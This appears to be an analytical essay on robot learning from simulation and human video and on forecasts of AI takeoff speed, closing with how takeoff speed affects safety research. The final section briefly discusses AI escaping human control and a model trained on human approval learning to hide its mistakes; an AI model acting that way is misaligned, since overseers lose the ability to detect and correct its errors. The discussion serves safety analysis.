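*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors. The team used motion capture to record about 1,560 real trials with objects such as bouncing balls, flapping cloth and twisted foam, then recreated 14 kinds of experiment in three simulators. No simulator was accurate across all the experiments. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape, all of which are common in housework. The team left most settings at their defaults, so careful tuning might have reduced the errors.

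Simulation has worked very well for some tasks. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) gives the example of drones that learned to race in simulation and then beat human champions. Racing drones avoid the worst problem, simulating contact, because they touch only air. But the survey also lists successes in assembling parts, where contact matters a great deal.

Robots would still have a lot to learn even with a perfect simulator. *RoboCasa365* (2026) offers 365 tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, with over 2,200 hours of demonstrations, most of them generated by computer. In August 2026, the electronics company Xiaomi reported a record score of 57.4% on this benchmark. In *WorldEdge* (2026), five trained models attempted household tasks in simulated houses and fully completed none of them. That result could partly reflect the reality gap in reverse, since models trained on real camera images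 may do badly on simulated ones.

### Knowledge from the web and from other robots

Developers build vision-language-action models for robots by taking a model pre-trained on images and text from the web, attaching a smaller network that produces arm movements, and training the result on robot recordings. A robot can learn from web data what an object is and what people use it for, but little about how hard to grip it.

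*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a model of this kind from Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up. The model could follow unusual requests, such as picking up the object a person would use to eat soup. It did even better when a second model, trained partly on web images and video, drew a picture of how the scene should look after the next step.

Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model *π0.7* (2026) includes a test with an air fryer, for which the company had collected no demonstrations of the full task. Asked to load a sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the company then used those spoken instructions to train it to do the task alone. When staff searched the training data, they found two of their own recordings that involved an air fryer and some from a public dataset,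 but all looked quite different from the test.

Recordings from one robot can also help another. Physical Intelligence collected its laundry-folding data mostly on small, light arms, and none of it on a pair of large industrial arms that the company's π0.7 model was later tested on. The model folded shirts with the large arms in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had also never tried this with the large arms, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts by remote control. The model also gripped the cloth differently, from directly above, whereas people steering the small arms often tilted the gripper.

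The operators' results also qualify Patel's point. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots and still failed about one time in five, so some robot failures probably come from awkward hardware and controls rather than a shortage of data.

### Learning from people's hands

Human video is much cheaper to collect than robot data because people can record it with a head-mounted camera while doing ordinary work. Software estimates how their hands move, and a model can then train on those movements as if the person were another kind of robot.

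Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this at Physical Intelligence. For each of four tasks, they left something out of the robot data and showed it only in a few hours of human video:

| Task | What only the human video showed | Human video | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home used in the test | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
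| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

The researchers then repeated the experiment with models that had pre-trained on less varied robot data. Human video didn't help models with no robot pre-training, or those pre-trained on a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. It helped substantially at three-quarters and above, and even more when pre-training included other kinds of robot. Models with broad pre-training also had similar internal representations of human and robot recordings, while models without it represented the two separately. Human video was nearly as useful as new data from the robot itself for the dresser and egg tasks, but robot data was clearly better for clearing the table.

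Later experiments used far more video. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added video to a fixed set of robot recordings and tested 20 tasks on real robots without further training. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also kept the robot data fixed, but trained its models further on the simulated kitchen tasks used in the test. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared hand tracking with a method in which a model infers a compact code for what changed between two frames and treats that code as the action.

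In the largest experiment, the company Dyna Robotics pre-trained its Dyna-2 model on a million hours of human video and no robot data. The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the model's scores on 14 tasks after some additional training on robots.

| Experiment | Human video, least and most (hours) | Score with least | Score with most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0 and 45,900 | 20.0% | 30.5% |
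| Yuan and colleagues (vision-language-action model) | 19 and 1,850 | 38.3% | 43.8% |
| *LAPT-Scale*, hand tracking | 0 and 5,000 | 55% | 55% |
| *LAPT-Scale*, inferred actions | 0 and 5,000 | 55% | 85% |
| Dyna-2 | 1,000 and 1,000,000 | 20% | 53% |

Human video usually helps, but the gains are uneven. With hand tracking, the *LAPT-Scale* robot reached 75% success at 3,000 hours of video, then fell to 55%, entirely because of one task with a cup. The gain in Yuan and colleagues' experiment is small and could be chance, since each score comes from 240 attempts, though a second type of model improved by a similar amount. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports steadier gains, with success on four real tasks rising at each increase in video from zero to 7,831 hours.

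Yuan and colleagues also found that more human video helped their models predict where a robot's wrist should go, but didn't reliably help them predict how it should turn or what the fingers should do. Errors in tracking human hands and differences between human and robot hands could explain this.

However, robots have learned delicate finger work after training on more video. *Motus2* (2026) covers five such tasks, including screwing in a light bulb. Robots that had trained on the target tasks but not on human video never succeeded. Adding human video raised success to 51%, and further general training on robot data raised it to 84%. *EgoScale*, by Zheng, Niu and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), used 20,854 hours of video and found that a robot could sometimes learn to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration, with up to 88% success. However, the robot's earlier training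 had already included folding, and the researchers gave it 100 demonstrations for most of their main tasks.

Dyna's results are the hardest to judge because the company designed and scored the tests itself and hasn't released the model. The model's score rose by an average of 11 points for each tenfold increase in video. At that rate, reaching 90% would take more than 2 billion hours of video, about as much as a million people would record in a year of full-time work. But averages can hide sudden gains. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the robot never succeeded with 100,000 hours of video or less and succeeded 90% of the time with a million.

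### Practising inside a learned simulator

A model can also learn from video to predict what will happen next. Such a world model takes the current scene and a proposed movement and generates video of what should follow. It could replace a hand-built simulator, so developers would not have to write out the physics of materials such as cloth.

*DreamDojo* is a world model that learned from 44,000 hours of human video, using inferred codes in place of missing records of movement. Its developers used it to estimate how often different versions of a robot model would succeed. According to a reader's notes on the DreamDojo paper (2026), the estimates had a correlation of 0.995 with real success rates, but this was based on only six versions. The estimates could also all be too high, because correlation measures only how closely they rose and fell with the real rates.

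World models also make physical errors. Wang and colleagues tested six video generators on simple events such as a swinging pendulum. The motion often followed the right kind of equation but had the wrong acceleration or timing. A robot that practised catching in a world model with these errors would learn to close its hand too early or too late.

Some developers now train one model to predict both video and movements, so that learning how scenes change also helps it choose actions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) describes one such model, and Dyna-2 is another. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, this design did better than a vision-language-action model when human video was scarce, but improved less as the amount of video grew.

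### Unfamiliar homes and workplaces

A general-purpose robot has to work in places its developers have never seen. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it three to six instructions in sequence. It did far better than the company's earlier models. Across their experiments, its success rate was often above 90% on tasks it had trained on and about 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

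Small changes to a robot's surroundings can affect its performance as much as moving it to a new house. Ma and colleagues changed the tablecloth and the lighting for four tasks their robot had practised. It succeeded 2.5% of the time without human video in its training and 67.5% of the time with 50,000 hours of video, so it still failed about a third of the time.

Most figures on how robots perform in workplaces come from the companies. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a robot at a laundry that worked without human help 92% of the time, so someone had to help for an average of nearly five minutes an hour. That might be good enough for a laundry with staff nearby, but not for a home with nobody there to help.

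Independent tests are scarce because they take so much work. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) draws on more than 700 real trials for each of just three tasks. According to the paper, general-purpose robot models still struggle in ordinary surroundings, where the camera angle, the wording of a request and the height of the table vary.

*X2Real* (2026) explains that laboratories also use different robots, rooms and rules, which makes their results hard to compare. The rules alone can change a score. The newsletter article on Dyna describes a planning model that scored 14% under one of the test procedures its developers published and 84% under another.

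### The mathematician and the small child

In Barnett's scenario, first-rate AI mathematicians would arrive before a robot as reliable as a small child. By late 2026, the mathematicians had arrived.

Whether robots have caught up with small children depends on the task. π0.7 can make espresso, fold boxes and peel vegetables, which few three-year-olds could do. But a three-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house, find a toy under a cushion and put it in a box without a demonstration in that room. A company's own tests found success rates of 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks, well short of a three-year-old's reliability. So events have followed the order Barnett described.

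His reason for expecting this order is less secure. He expected it if easily collected data transferred badly to robots, yet human video and recordings from other robots now help a good deal. Mathematics may instead have moved faster because a computer can check an answer in moments, while a robot has to attempt each task in real time and someone has to reset the objects afterwards. The results so far don't rule out a gap of decades, but they make one look less likely than it did in 2023.

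### Whether every new setting needs its own data

The more hopeful interpretation is that transfer appears once pre-training is broad enough. This fits Kareer and colleagues' finding that the same human video helped a broadly trained model but not a narrowly trained one. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data hurt its performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Ma and colleagues also found that extra hours of video helped more when they covered more tasks and places. If this pattern continues, a company could eventually train one model that works almost anywhere.

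But most of the successes still used data about the setting or task being tested. Kareer and colleagues filmed people in the same homes where the robot would later tidy up, which made the local data cheaper to collect but still necessary. Dyna Robotics promises that robots can master new tasks with "just hours of local fine-tuning", which is little data but still has to be collected for each task. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload their own data to fine-tune its models. This suggests that the models don't yet work well enough everywhere without fine-tuning, though customers may only want to make a good robot more dependable.

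It is also hard to tell how new a "new" task is. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is so large that they can't rule out related skills appearing in it under another label. They argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces anyway. That is a fair answer for a customer who only wants the job done, but a forecaster needs to know how different a task can be from the training data before the robot fails.

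A better measure would be how much local data a robot needs to reach a fixed standard, such as 95% success in a new home, and how that changes as pre-training gets broader. If a robot needs ten hours of local data after training in 100 homes, one hour after 10,000 and a few minutes after a million, broader pre-training is replacing local data. If the figure instead levels off at five hours, every new setting will still need its own data, however much video companies collect. That remaining need would be the robot version of the transfer gap that Barnett measured in text.

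Researchers could run this test now by varying the number of homes in the training data while keeping the total hours the same. Outsiders should choose the test homes after training has finished, and any human video filmed there should count as local data. Researchers would also need many more attempts than the usual 10 or 20 per task. A robot with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of completing 20 attempts without a failure. It would take about 300 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time.

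## From these answers to a forecast of takeoff speed

If dependable household robots stay far behind AI mathematicians, two people looking back on the same decade could disagree about whether takeoff was fast. In his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson distinguishes two meanings of takeoff speed: how quickly AI improves as it reaches and passes human level, and how quickly its effect on the world grows. Forecasters have proposed at least four measures of takeoff speed, which combine the two in different ways.

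### Four ways to time a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The start and end of that period are both hard to date.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would need growth of about 19% a year for four years, which would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

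Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. The end of this period is about where Bostrom's measure of takeoff begins. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could carry it out within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson thought 5% would be too early a starting point, because a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might account for it, and 50% too late, because AI might already be transforming the economy. The first 20% of tasks are worth roughly $10 trillion a year, a fifth of what the world pays for labour.

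In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra suggests measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft make in each calendar year. She prefers this to Bostrom's measure partly because people use "AGI" loosely. Those who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a weaker kind of AI, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer.

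Cotra's measure also shows how widely people disagree. On the fast view, AI that has automated AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology barely changes during those months, then makes centuries' worth of progress in a few months or less. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself so quickly until machines also do the physical work behind it, such as making chips, so the transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, because they think automated science would make research modestly faster or merely stop it from slowing down.

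Suppose AI can automate a fifth of mental work at the start of 2028 and all of it by 2030, and becomes superintelligent six months later. Suppose also that dependable robots don't arrive until around 2040.

| Measure | What happens in this imagined future | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | From 20% to 100% of tasks in two years | Fast |
| Bostrom's | From human level to superintelligence in six months | Fast |
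| Cotra's | Three years of physical technology per calendar year through the 2030s, because experiments still need human hands | Slow |
| Christiano's | Output doubles between 2036 and 2040, then doubles again in 2041 | Slow |

People who hold the fast view would reject this example, since they expect a superintelligence to solve robotics within months. Conversely, a chip shortage could hold AI near human level for a decade while cheap robots let people use it everywhere. That would be slow by Bostrom's measure but might be fast by Christiano's.

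Output can also lag behind shifts in power. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output only began to grow noticeably faster in the nineteenth century. AI could similarly give someone decisive power, or escape human control, before growth figures showed anything unusual.

### Davidson's first estimate

Davidson's slides contain a version of his 2023 calculation simple enough to do by hand: the gap in effective compute, in orders of magnitude, divided by the speed of crossing it. To estimate the speed, he started from the previous decade and adjusted each source of growth:

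| Source of growth | Previous decade (orders of magnitude a year) | During takeoff (orders of magnitude a year) |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper computing | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

He expected spending to grow more slowly as companies approached the limits of their budgets and of the world's chip supply, and he expected AI to double the pace of research on chips and algorithms. With a median gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts 2.7 years, which he rounded to 3. The result ranges from half a year with his aggressive inputs (a gap of 1 order of magnitude and a speed of 2 per year) to 16 years with his conservative ones (a gap of 8 and a speed of 0.5).

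Mixing these inputs shows which matters more. The table gives the length of takeoff in years, with Davidson's own three cases on the diagonal:

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed of 2 a year | Speed of 1.3 a year | Speed of 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.2 | 16 |

The size of the gap affects the length of takeoff more than the speed does. Going from the smallest gap to the largest makes takeoff eight times longer at any speed, while going from the fastest speed to the slowest makes it four times longer. Better measurements of software progress change the result less than one might expect. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and AI does not speed this up, the total speed is 1.5 and takeoff lasts 2.3 years.

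Davidson's reasons for expecting a small gap included the large effect of brain size on intelligence in animals and the difficulty of automating just a fifth of a job. His reasons for expecting a large one included the variety of tasks in the economy and AI's uneven suitability for them. The evidence on transfer favours a large gap. Models that can solve nearly all the problems in the hardest mathematics benchmark still fail most freelance projects, and practice in one kind of work only partly improves performance in another. But some of those failures may come from missing data, which Davidson's framework leaves out, so nobody can use them to estimate how many orders of magnitude the gap spans.

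His full report for Open Philanthropy replaced the division with a simulation of the economy, run many times with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. In these simulations, an early AGI usually came with a fast takeoff. If AGI needs only 100 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, the gap can't exceed a factor of 100. The largest run would also still use a small share of the world's chips, so a company could cross much of the gap just by using more of them.

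Davidson accepted that 20% was an arbitrary starting point. His slides also track how fast world output grows as full automation approaches. In the median results, output is doubling every 21 years a decade before full automation, every 8.4 years five years before, every 2.4 years two years before, and every 0.7 years one year before. By rough interpolation, output would grow by about 80% in the four years before its first one-year doubling began. Davidson's median case would therefore narrowly count as fast by Christiano's test, though the simulation assumes that companies put new AI to work without delay.

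Davidson offered only a guess about the period after AGI, which Bostrom's definition covers. He thought superintelligence would more likely than not follow within a year, because AGI would increase research effort on software more than tenfold.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the performance of recent AI systems instead of the human brain. It covers the period after AI becomes able to do research in more detail, and divides progress into three stages.

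1. AI automates programming. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire programming staff.
2. AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without human help until it reaches superintelligence. The model's authors define this as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, in virtually all mental work.

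Research taste gets its own stage because experiment compute is scarce. Faster coding doesn't let a company run more experiments, but better taste lets it learn more from each one. Progress then accelerates only if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. In that case, called a "taste-only singularity", better taste alone, with no extra chips, makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last.

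With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the authors, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so this doesn't happen, though it does in 38% of simulations. Overall, Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance of doing so within three. He raised his own estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and manufacturing, or that companies switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

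The group had used a simpler model for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The new model moved the arrival of a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. Most of the change came from correcting the model rather than from news about AI. In the comparison that gives a five-year difference, about two years came from a smaller estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. The old model's estimate had contained a bug and neglected diminishing returns. Including experiment compute in the model accounted for about one more year, and slower growth in chips and staff for another.

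### Criticisms and revisions

The first stage originally relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of programming task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The forecasters extended the trend until it reached the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knows what horizon is required, and in its April 2026 revision, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of it from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

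In *METR's A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032 (2026)*, Thomas Kwa objected that the AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable numbers and is far too sensitive to some of them. One, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa offered a model with eight:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

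f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of increase. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much labour once AI has automated half of all tasks. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second line, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how steeply automation rises from there.

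Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research was 2032. In most simulations, software became between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. The results depended most on β and v. The relative importance of labour and compute had only a modest effect on the date, because Kwa assumed that both would keep growing quickly. That dispute matters more if the stock of chips is fixed.

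Kwa's range for v implies that effective compute must grow 4.5-fold to 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes 3 to 8.4 orders of magnitude. Davidson's range for the gap in his own model was 1 to 8 orders of magnitude. The two ranges cover different tasks, but forecasters were not much surer three years later how far partial automation is from full automation. Kwa's model also doesn't extend to takeoff in Bostrom's sense, because it doesn't treat research taste separately.

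In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The extra speed must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be early 2030.

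All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but they admitted they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. The same revision added the time needed to retrain a model with each new algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In December, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the latest version to test a rule requiring companies to wait 60 days before using a new model for research. The delay to superintelligence was only about twice as long as the wait, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

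The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all of them expected one in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown.

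This is a big change to base on one estimate about one company, especially when the estimate has such a wide range. At 1.3 times the historical rate, Anthropic would be much closer to Google DeepMind, which reported no significant speed-up in October. The group had also changed its forecasts in 2025, making them several years later before moving them earlier again.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

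A company can make progress twice as fast without being in an intelligence explosion. In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

return to research × response of research to better AI × response of AI to better software > 1

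Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is r in the insight view. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year.

They measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate the third number at about 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and index scores. At that value, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

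The second number, how much each point adds to research productivity, is the least certain, so they calculate how large it would have to be for software to keep doubling at a steady pace. When r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last only if research effort has also doubled. The 4.5 points gained from one doubling must therefore double research productivity, which is about 15% per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

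To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. With that figure, the product of the three numbers is 0.56, well below 1.

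Both the fourfold gain and the value of r are open to question. Staff probably overestimate their gains, and total research effort rises by less than their productivity. On the other side, Ho's tenfold rate of software progress would raise r to about 2.1 if research inputs still triple. The table shows the product for each combination:

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Rise per point | Product if software improves 3-fold a year | Product if software improves 10-fold a year |
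|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Only the staff's own estimate combined with Ho's rate passes the threshold. That combination is probably too generous, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the rate of software progress, which is poorly measured.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earliest. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This is partly because even doubling AI's contribution hardly changes the total when that contribution is close to zero.

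The AI Futures Project's uplift trend gives a rough idea of how far this can go. Suppose the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles every five months while the index rises 15 points a year. Each point then adds about 2% to programmers' output when AI makes them 1.25 times as fast, 5.5% when it makes them twice as fast, and 8% when it makes them four times as fast. The figure keeps rising but never passes 11%. If the extra speed doubles every three and a half months, the limit is 16%, and the figure reaches the 15% threshold only when programmers are about 20 times as fast as they would be without AI. Programming is only part of research, so programmers would have to be faster still for research as a whole to reach the threshold. The trend might steepen as AI takes over the last programming tasks, as it does in the full AI Futures Model.

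Even above the threshold, acceleration might not last. Suppose training depends on two processes that each take half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress might be very fast for a while, but even if that process came to need no computing at all, the total would only halve. Acceleration might also be confined to tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, while AI improved slowly at most other work. In that case, too, takeoff would look fast inside the laboratory but slow in the economy.

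The calculation leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and the company uses it to buy more chips and data. That loop could push the whole system past its threshold even if the software loop stayed below 1. So a product of 0.56 is evidence against a software intelligence explosion in the recent past, but not against faster AI progress generally.

### What forecasters expected

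In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

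The two groups nearly agreed on what would follow if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, with the superforecasters' median rising to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. They disagreed much more about the effects on society. For every extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The difference remained wide when both groups assumed that progress had already sped up threefold or even tenfold. Many superforecasters could accept a fast takeoff in AI's abilities without expecting a fast takeoff in its effects on society.

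The medians are fragile because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The question will also be hard to settle, because the answer depends on how much extra compute developers would have needed to match a new model if they had used old methods.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. This is three times the experts' figure, but Clark was forecasting a different event. AI could take over all the work of building its successor without making that work three times as fast, if the work also became harder or had to wait for chips.

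Recent experience is a reason to adjust the survey figures upwards. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen. His own forecasts were also too slow. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

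But forecasters who expected a very fast takeoff have been wrong in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities in their scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, even before allowing for slower growth in chips and staff.

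All these scores concern benchmarks, revenue and similar measures over a year or two when AI did only part of the research. They show who judged the recent trend well, but not who understands what happens once AI does nearly all the research. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast is a more direct test. It will have been too early if companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately held AI back.

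## What takeoff speed changes for technical safety work

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment) and to limit the damage when those systems don't. Takeoff speed matters to them because it affects how many other people will have time to work on the same problems.

### A few specialists or a large industry

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a 2022 essay that in a fast takeoff, AI has little effect on the world before AGI arrives. The risk of AI escaping human control never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already worried about it have to do most of the research. They can work as scientists in other fields do, by choosing a technical problem and trying to solve it.

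In a slow takeoff, AI becomes very important well before AGI. Alignment problems show up in ordinary products that are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies assign many engineers to fix the problems. Early researchers are in effect collaborating with a much larger group that will arrive later and may be less cautious, so they should look for the parts of the problem that this group will neglect. That requires predicting what other people will find obvious, as well as how AI will develop.

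This changed how Shlegeris saw two well-known proposals, debate and adversarial training. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them. He came to think that companies would adopt simple versions of both anyway, because anyone with a capable model will use it to help check the next one. He thought the inventors' main contribution was working out how far such methods could go.

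Matthew Barnett drew on this essay in his 2023 talk and offered the rule of thumb that society will solve more problems by default if takeoff is slower. Researchers who misjudge the speed may spend years on a problem that others would have solved without them.

Readers of the essay doubted that a large industry would solve the right problems. One argued that companies have a reason to fix failures their customers can see, but not failures their customers can't see. Training on human approval may teach a model to hide its mistakes, since a hidden mistake earns the same score as no mistake. Someone replied that most machine-learning researchers could tell from using Facebook that its news feed was optimized for clicks, and that small AI disasters would also get people's attention. The critic answered that Facebook had changed its feed in response to such complaints, but any harm that nobody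 noticed would have remained.

Another reader imagined engineers fixing a self-driving car with 1,001 separate patches, none of which would help with AGI. A third said that some research takes a fixed amount of time no matter how many people work on it. If that research takes a year longer than the takeoff, people who start it when the takeoff begins can't finish in time.

### Why fast takeoffs may deserve more attention

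An older argument favours working on fast takeoffs even if they are unlikely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, expected a slow takeoff to go better. Researchers would know what kind of AI they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable, and public concern might increase the total amount of work hundreds of times over. But they thought an extra researcher would make much more difference by preparing for a fast takeoff, because so few others would be working on it.

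Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers, N, adds the same amount to the chance of success. The value of one more researcher is then proportional to 1/N. Suppose also that 100 people would work on the problem in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one, and that the probability of a fast takeoff is 10%:

- Fast: 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001
- Slow: 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00009

Work aimed at the fast case is worth about 11 times as much, although the slow case is nine times as likely.

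This result depends heavily on the 1/N rule. If value fell as 1/√N instead, the two kinds of work would be worth almost the same. The calculation also assumes that 1% more research does the same amount of good in both cases. If people who know what kind of AI they face do work five times as valuable, the advantage of fast-case work shrinks from 11-fold to about twofold.

A fast takeoff might also leave so few researchers that they have almost no chance of success. To see the effect, suppose the chance of success is N/(N + H), where H is the number of researchers needed for an even chance:

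| Researchers needed for an even chance (H) | Chance of success, fast takeoff | Chance of success, slow takeoff | Value of fast-case work relative to slow-case work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 99% | 280 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.13 |

If the problem is easy, extra researchers add little in a slow takeoff. If it takes 10,000 people to have an even chance of solving it, an extra researcher still adds about four times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. But a slow takeoff is nine times as likely, so the researcher's expected contribution is greater there.

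Nobody knows how hard the problem is. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project article raised this point, one reply was that it should change the conclusion only modestly, because no existing argument about the difficulty is very robust. The table supports this. With equal weight on all four rows, fast-case work is still worth about nine times as much as slow-case work, because the easy cases dominate the average. Someone confident that the problem is very hard should favour slow-case work instead.

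The comparison also assumes that all work on slow takeoffs is equally crowded, but Shlegeris advises researchers to find the parts that the crowd will miss. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 would work on one such part, and that it accounts for a tenth of what decides the outcome. Under the 1/N rule, an extra researcher there is worth 0.9 × 0.1/200, or 0.00045. That is five times the value of average slow-case work and nearly half the value of fast-case work.

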